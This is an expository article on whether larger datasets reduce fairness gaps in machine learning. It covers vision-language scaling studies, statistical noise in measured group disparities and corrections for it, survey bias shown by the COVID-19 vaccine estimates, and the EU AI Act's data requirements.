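In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) varied the size of a dataset without changing its source. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion, so the three datasets had the same expected mix of content. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, repeating the smallest dataset about 100 times, so the amount of computation was also the same.

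Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard tests, which mostly reflect Western content, but it improved results on tests with images from many cultures. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, a medium-sized model's accuracy at identifying the country or region of an image rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Performance also improved more for less common languages than for common ones.

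As a random sample grows, the share of rare content stays constant but its quantity increases. Pages in Telugu, an Indian language, made up 0.036% of the data, or about 360,000 pairs in the smallest dataset and 36 million in the largest. The models trained on more data therefore had far more distinct examples to learn from.

Better results for underserved groups did not always mean smaller gaps. The next table shows the differences in object recognition accuracy, in percentage points, between income levels on Dollar Street and between world regions on GeoDE, another collection of everyday images.

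| Gap | Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Income | Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Income | Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Region | Small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Region | Medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Region | Large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset reduced disparities. The regional gaps shrank slightly, but the income gap narrowed clearly only in the small model and remained near 30 points in all three models. Gender bias did not change. At every dataset size, the models matched random images with "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time. Their associations between gender and occupations, such as secretary and manager, also did not weaken.

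Changing the data mix had clearer effects on rare languages. Seven of them together made up 0.8% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1% by repeating its examples, which substantially improved results in those languages and only slightly lowered them in the common ones.

Developers often use an existing model to discard image-text pairs whose text seems a poor match for the image. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion pairs selected in this way with a random English sample of the same size. The filtered data gave better results on Western tests but worse ones on cultural diversity and fairness. *No Filter* (2024) compared a model trained on 1 billion English pairs with one trained on the same number of pairs from around the world. The worldwide data raised accuracy on Dollar Street from 46.1% to 48.3% but lowered it on ImageNet, a standard Western-oriented test, from 67.0%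 to 66.3%.

More data can also make a model's biases more like those of the society it learns from. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the judgments people make about strangers' characters from their faces, and found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets had patterns of bias closer to those of humans.

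### Average improvement and particular communities

Developers often justify larger datasets with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's average error falls as its size, training data or computation grows. But the average can improve while the model gets worse for some people. If accuracy rises by 10 points for 90% of users and falls by 20 points for the rest, average accuracy still rises by 7 points.

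Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, make a more fundamental objection, which is that communities may disagree about what counts as better performance. Their argument has four steps:

1. A measure of performance depends on whose data researchers use to calculate it.
2. As datasets about people grow, they include more communities.
3. Those communities can have incompatible ideas of what a good result is.
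4. The risk that one measure fails to suit everyone therefore grows with the dataset.

According to research on India, caste and religion are central to fairness there, but the usual measures reflect American law and Western philosophy. If a model is tested only for differences between US racial categories, its results could improve steadily while its treatment of lower-caste users gets worse.

The second step is plausible for a service that spreads from one country to many, but it depends on how the data grows. Ten times as many records from one town may add few new communities. The fourth step is a risk, but the argument includes no measure of how often it occurs. The argument is therefore a reason to check results for each community, but it does not show that larger datasets usually make results worse for some of them.

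Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested part of this concern by measuring whether gaps between kinds of text close as language models grow. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. If the error on each kind of text follows a scaling law of the form E = αF^(−β), where F is the amount of computation, then the ratio of two errors is

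E₁/E₂ = (α₁/α₂) × F^(β₂ − β₁)

The first factor reflects the initial difference, and the exponent reflects the difference in how fast the errors fall. If the error on the first kind of text falls more slowly, β₁ is smaller than β₂ and the ratio grows with computation.

On a test of academic knowledge, the gaps between subjects shrank with scale. With one text collection, the models' error was initially 29% higher in the humanities than in science and technology, but the difference fell to within 5% at the largest scale. Held and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted written English from ten countries or regions. Predictions improved for all ten, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. Predictions improved faster for varieties with more English speakers online,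 with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84.

The ratio of the errors grew slowly, by 0.3% to 0.9% for every tenfold increase in computation. This ratio can grow while the difference between the errors shrinks. If one error falls from 1.00 to 0.50 and the other from 1.10 to 0.56, the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.12 but the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

Held and colleagues increased model size and training data together, so these trends do not isolate the effect of data. The models were also small by current standards, and the trends may not continue in larger ones. The experiment supports the narrower point that scaling can benefit some communities more than others. It used the same measure of error for every variety of English, so it could not test whether speakers of different varieties want different things from a language model.

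## What the size of a dataset can and cannot show

Studies of dataset size usually compare the gap between groups measured on a small dataset with the gap measured on a large one. If the test set grew too, the measured gap can shrink simply because the measurement became less noisy. Readers can also learn little from the number of rows about which people a dataset leaves out.

### How chance creates gaps

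Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% in each of two groups, so there is no true gap. If a test set contains 100 people with the outcome from each group, the model might, by chance, identify 63 in one group and 56 in the other, a measured gap of 7 points.

With m such people in each group, the difference between the two measured TPRs has a standard deviation of

s = √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / m)

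The average size of the measured gap, ignoring its direction, is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.8s. For m = 100, s is 6.9 points and the average measured gap is 5.5 points. The table shows how these figures change with the size of the test set, and includes a case with TPRs of 62.5% and 57.5%.

| People with the outcome in each group | Average measured gap, true gap of 0 | Average measured gap, true gap of 5 points | 95% margin of error |
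|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 points | 6.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.55 points | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |

If there is no true gap, making the test set 100 times as large cuts the average measured gap to a tenth, although neither the model nor society has changed. The effect is smaller when the true gap is large compared with the margin of error. A true gap of 15 points, for example, averages 15.1 points when measured with only 100 people.

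The inflation comes from ignoring the direction of the gap. If researchers decide in advance which group's rate to subtract from the other's and keep the sign, the chance errors cancel on average, though any single measurement can still be far off.

A test set can be large enough to measure demographic parity but too small to measure the true positive rate (TPR), which uses only the people whose true label is positive. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 10%, that is 100 people.

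### Summary measures over many groups

When there are more than two groups, researchers often reduce the results to one number, such as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries and found that chance inflates all of them.

One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is 80% accurate for every group. By chance alone, the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and the highest would typically be about 28 points above the lowest.

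The inflation also depends on the number of groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for everyone and a developer tests it on 5,000 people. The gap in measured accuracy between the best and worst groups will average about 6 points if the people are split evenly into 15 age groups, and about 12 points if they are split evenly into 40 language groups. The developer could wrongly conclude that the model has larger disparities by language than by age.

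Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance of performance across groups, because a simple formula gives its inflation. Let σ_k² be the sampling variance of the result for group k, and K the number of groups. Then

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) × Σ σ_k²

Their correction subtracts the estimated sampling variance from the measured variance between groups and sets any negative result to zero. For a group of n people with measured accuracy Y, the estimated sampling variance is Y(1 − Y)/n. In the simulation with 50 people per group, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. If the measured variance were 0.0052, the corrected variance would be 0.0020, and the standard deviation between groups would fall from 7.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

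Researchers often calculate a margin of error for this variance with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set and recalculates the variance. Each resample adds a second round of chance variation, about as large as the first, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much for each group: 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n². The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with equal-sized groups.

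| True accuracy of the groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| From 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change the conclusion on a real benchmark. Lum and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model on UCI Adult and compared its true positive rate (TPR) across five racial groups and across eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals ruled out equal TPRs in both comparisons, but the double-corrected intervals did not.

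A result that fails to rule out equality between groups does not show that they are equal. The smallest racial group had about 130 people in the test set and the largest had about 12,600, but the variance gives them equal weight, so noise in the small groups can hide a difference between large ones. Comparing the large groups directly can still detect it. On the reconstructed Adult data, for example, the gap between white and Black people is larger than its margin of error.

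The correction also fails for the smallest groups. In a group of one, the measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so Y(1 − Y)/n is zero, as if the result were exact. Lum and colleagues report that some combinations of race and ten-year age band in Adult have only one member.

### Small intersectional groups

Intersectional groups combine several attributes, such as race, sex and age, and they shrink quickly as researchers add more. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12, or 2,592, groups.

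If a million people fell evenly into these groups, each would have about 386 members. With a base rate of 10%, about 39 people in each group would have the outcome, and a measured TPR of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. An auditor who tested every group at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 130 groups even if no true gaps existed.

Some groups are too small for any result to establish a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates where this limit lies for demographic parity. If a model gives 30% of all people a negative prediction, at least 6 members of a group of 10 must receive one before the group's disadvantage is statistically significant. If the overall share is 50%, at least 9 must. If it is 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions. A group of 35 that the model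 treats like everyone else still has a 2.5% chance (0.9³⁵) of receiving only negative predictions, and the chance is higher in smaller groups.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their significance test with a fixed rule under which any demographic parity gap above 10 points counts as unfair. They split COMPAS and Adult into training and test data in 20 random ways and trained a new model each time. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap was above 10 points in about half the splits but was never statistically significant. For one large group in Adult, the gap was statistically significant even though it was not above 10 points.

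Enlarging a test set can therefore make a model look fairer under a rule that sets a fixed limit on the gap, because the gap exceeds the limit by chance less often, but less fair under a significance test, because the test can detect smaller gaps. In the earlier example, a TPR gap of 1.5 points is statistically significant when each group includes 10,000 people with the outcome, although it may matter little in practice.

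*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap beyond its margin of error. A measured gap of 12 points scores 0 if the margin is 14 points and 9 if it is 3. This prevents developers from sacrificing accuracy to remove gaps that may be due to chance. But the score tends to rise as the test set grows, even if the true gap stays the same, so a higher score on a larger dataset does not necessarily mean the model is less fair.

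Another approach multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data, which reduces the influence of small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for those groups. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If that group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 points. If the developer adds more people from the group until it makes up 20%, and the accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 14 points, which gives the developer a reason not to add them.

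Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking what accuracy the evidence supports for every group. For a group with a measured accuracy of 70%, a 90% confidence interval runs from 62.5% to 77.5% with 100 members tested and from 69.2% to 70.8% with 10,000. Regulators reward developers for testing more people if they use the lower end of the interval, but may reward them for testing fewer if they use the upper end. This approach sets a minimum standard but does not measure the gap between groups.

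A margin of error for each group makes the results easier to interpret, whichever rule an auditor uses. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) calculates this margin for every subgroup. For the AUC, it uses a special method in groups of 50 or fewer, where the standard method is unreliable.

### A gap that fell without using the extra data

It can be hard to attribute a smaller gap between groups to a larger dataset, as a study of medical images illustrates. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested language models that accept both images and text. They put a few labelled cases from a larger pool into a model's prompt as examples, without training the model further. They compared several ways of choosing the examples, including their own method, FADS, which balances the examples by demographic group and diagnosis.

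They then doubled the pool from 2,500 cases to 5,000. The table shows the race gap, the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among racial groups. The last column subtracts the change for the model that received no examples.

| How the examples were chosen | Gap, 2,500 cases | Gap, 5,000 cases | Change | Change beyond "no examples" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.90 points | 23.29 points | −11.61 | 0 |
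| At random | 32.49 points | 21.54 points | −10.95 | +0.66 |
| By similarity to the patient's case | 38.02 points | 23.29 points | −14.73 | −3.12 |
| FADS | 36.46 points | 21.54 points | −14.92 | −3.31 |

Li, Gu and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset generally reduces the race gap. But the gap also fell by 11.6 points for a model that received no examples from the dataset, and the dataset's size cannot have affected that model. Something else must have changed, most likely the test set, though they do not state whether it did. On their main set of 1,000 glaucoma test cases, the race gap without examples was only 11.3 points, less than the reported fall, so the figures in the table must come from other cases or another model.

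The larger pool could explain at most the remaining 3 points or so for two of the methods. Li, Gu and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error for this experiment. If one racial group had 100 test cases and an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error for that accuracy alone would be about 9 points. At 5,000 cases, there are also two pairs of methods in which both methods have the same gap to two decimal places. This would be an unlikely coincidence in large groups, so a few predictions in a small group may have determined the results.

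Another inconsistency in the paper is that one table lists an accuracy of 65.3% and a race gap of 4.15 points for choosing examples by similarity, while another table lists the same figures for FADS. The study is therefore very weak evidence that more data reduced a disparity.

### How people enter a dataset

A measurement can be precise and still be wrong if the people in the dataset differ from the rest of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error in an average:

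error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of people in the population, n is the number in the dataset, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between being in the dataset and having the outcome.

To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let f = n/N. The dataset's average minus the population's average equals the covariance of R and the outcome, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula.

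Suppose half of a population of 1,000,000 has an outcome, so σ is 0.5. A dataset contains 100,000 of these people, and ρ is 0.05. This correlation arises if the dataset includes 11.5% of the people with the outcome and 8.5% of the others. The error is then

0.05 × √(900,000/100,000) × 0.5 = 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075

The dataset would give a rate of 57.5% instead of 50%. The usual formula for a random sample would give a margin of error of only 0.3 points.

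Meng also calculated how large a random sample would have to be to have the same typical error. Its size is approximately

n / (N − n) × 1/ρ²

In the example, the dataset is worth 1/9 × 400, or about 44, random respondents. If it grew to cover half the population and ρ stayed the same, it would be worth only 400. Random selection works well because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N, which is 0.001 here.

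Calculating ρ requires a figure from another source, such as an election result, because the dataset has no outcomes for people outside it. Using a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

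The formula also applies within each group, so uneven selection can create or hide a gap. If a dataset samples members of group A at random and selects members of group B as in the example, it will show a difference of 7.5 points between the groups even if their base rates are the same.

For a group's true positive rate (TPR), the population is everyone in the group who has the outcome. The error in the estimated TPR depends on whether the people in this population whom the model predicts correctly are more likely than the others to be in the test set. For example, a lender that tests a credit model mainly on people with long credit files may overestimate the model's TPR in a group where short files are common. The formula applies to averages, so it does not give the error of a model trained on the data.

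### Vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided an unusual chance to compare large surveys with official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

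| Survey | Average responses per round | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official counts also had errors, because some vaccinations were reported late. But even a 10% error in the counts would be less than 10 percentage points, too little to explain the results of the two large surveys.

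Part of the problem was that the Facebook sample underrepresented some groups. People with no more than a high school education made up 39% of American adults, but only 21% of the sample, even after weighting. Black people made up 12% of adults and 6% of the weighted sample. Both groups had lower vaccination rates, so their underrepresentation raised the estimate.

The Census Bureau weighted its Household Pulse responses by education and race. The weighted sample closely matched the population on both, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Either the people who responded were more likely to be vaccinated than others of the same race and education, or the survey had some other error that weighting did not correct.

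Comparisons between states were not reliable either. Bradley and colleagues compared each survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate with the official ranking. In March 2021, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings) was 0.31 for the Facebook survey and 0.26 for the Household Pulse. By May it had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, although the errors in the national estimates had grown. A survey's comparisons between groups can therefore improve even as its estimate of the overall rate gets worse.

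*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents estimated vaccination less accurately than one with a median of 2,700.

### What documentation and law require

Better documentation can help readers judge how a dataset was made. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, standard questionnaires that a dataset's creators fill in. The questions include whether the dataset is a sample from a larger population, how its creators chose the sample, and how subgroups, such as those defined by age or gender, are distributed within it.

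The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used in high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires training and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must examine the data for possible biases and identify any gaps.

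Many developers do not have to meet these requirements yet. Amendments now in force postpone the high-risk obligations for many systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change.

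The amendments also let more organizations use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, because measuring a group's error rate requires knowing who belongs to it. The original Act allowed such use only by providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends this to organizations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

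Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under Article 13, a high-risk system's instructions must describe its performance for specific groups and give relevant information about its datasets, but only "when appropriate". The article does not mention margins of error or how many people were tested in each group. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if its data reflects the place and setting where people will use it.

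A dataset can be representative by a reasonable standard and still reveal little about disparities. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a representative test set of 10,000 people contains 100 of its members, of whom perhaps 10 have the outcome. A dataset can also have the right group shares but overrepresent people with the outcome, as in the Household Pulse. Group counts also don't show whether the recorded outcomes are biased.

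### Figures to ask for

Before accepting that more data reduced a disparity, or failed to reduce it, a reader should ask for:

1. The number of people from each group in the training and test sets at each dataset size, and how many of them have the outcome.
2. Each group's own error rates as well as the gap, because a gap can close when results for the better-served group get worse.
3. The margin of error for the change in the gap. If two separate test sets give gaps of 14 and 10 points, each with a margin of 6, the fall of 4 points has a margin of about 8.5.
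4. Results from a single, unchanged test set, and from a comparison model that cannot use the extra data.
5. The variation in the gap between models trained on different random samples of the same size.
6. How people entered the dataset, what share of the eligible population they represent, and how the dataset's averages compare with a reliable outside source.

Showing that more data did not help also requires a test set large enough to detect an improvement. Suppose extra training data cuts a TPR gap from 10 points to 5, and researchers measure each gap on a separate test set. With TPRs near 60%, each test set would need about 3,000 people with the outcome from each group to give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant reduction. The usual Adult test set has only about 165 Black people with high incomes. At the same rate of high incomes, a test set with 3,000 would need about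 25,000 Black people in total.
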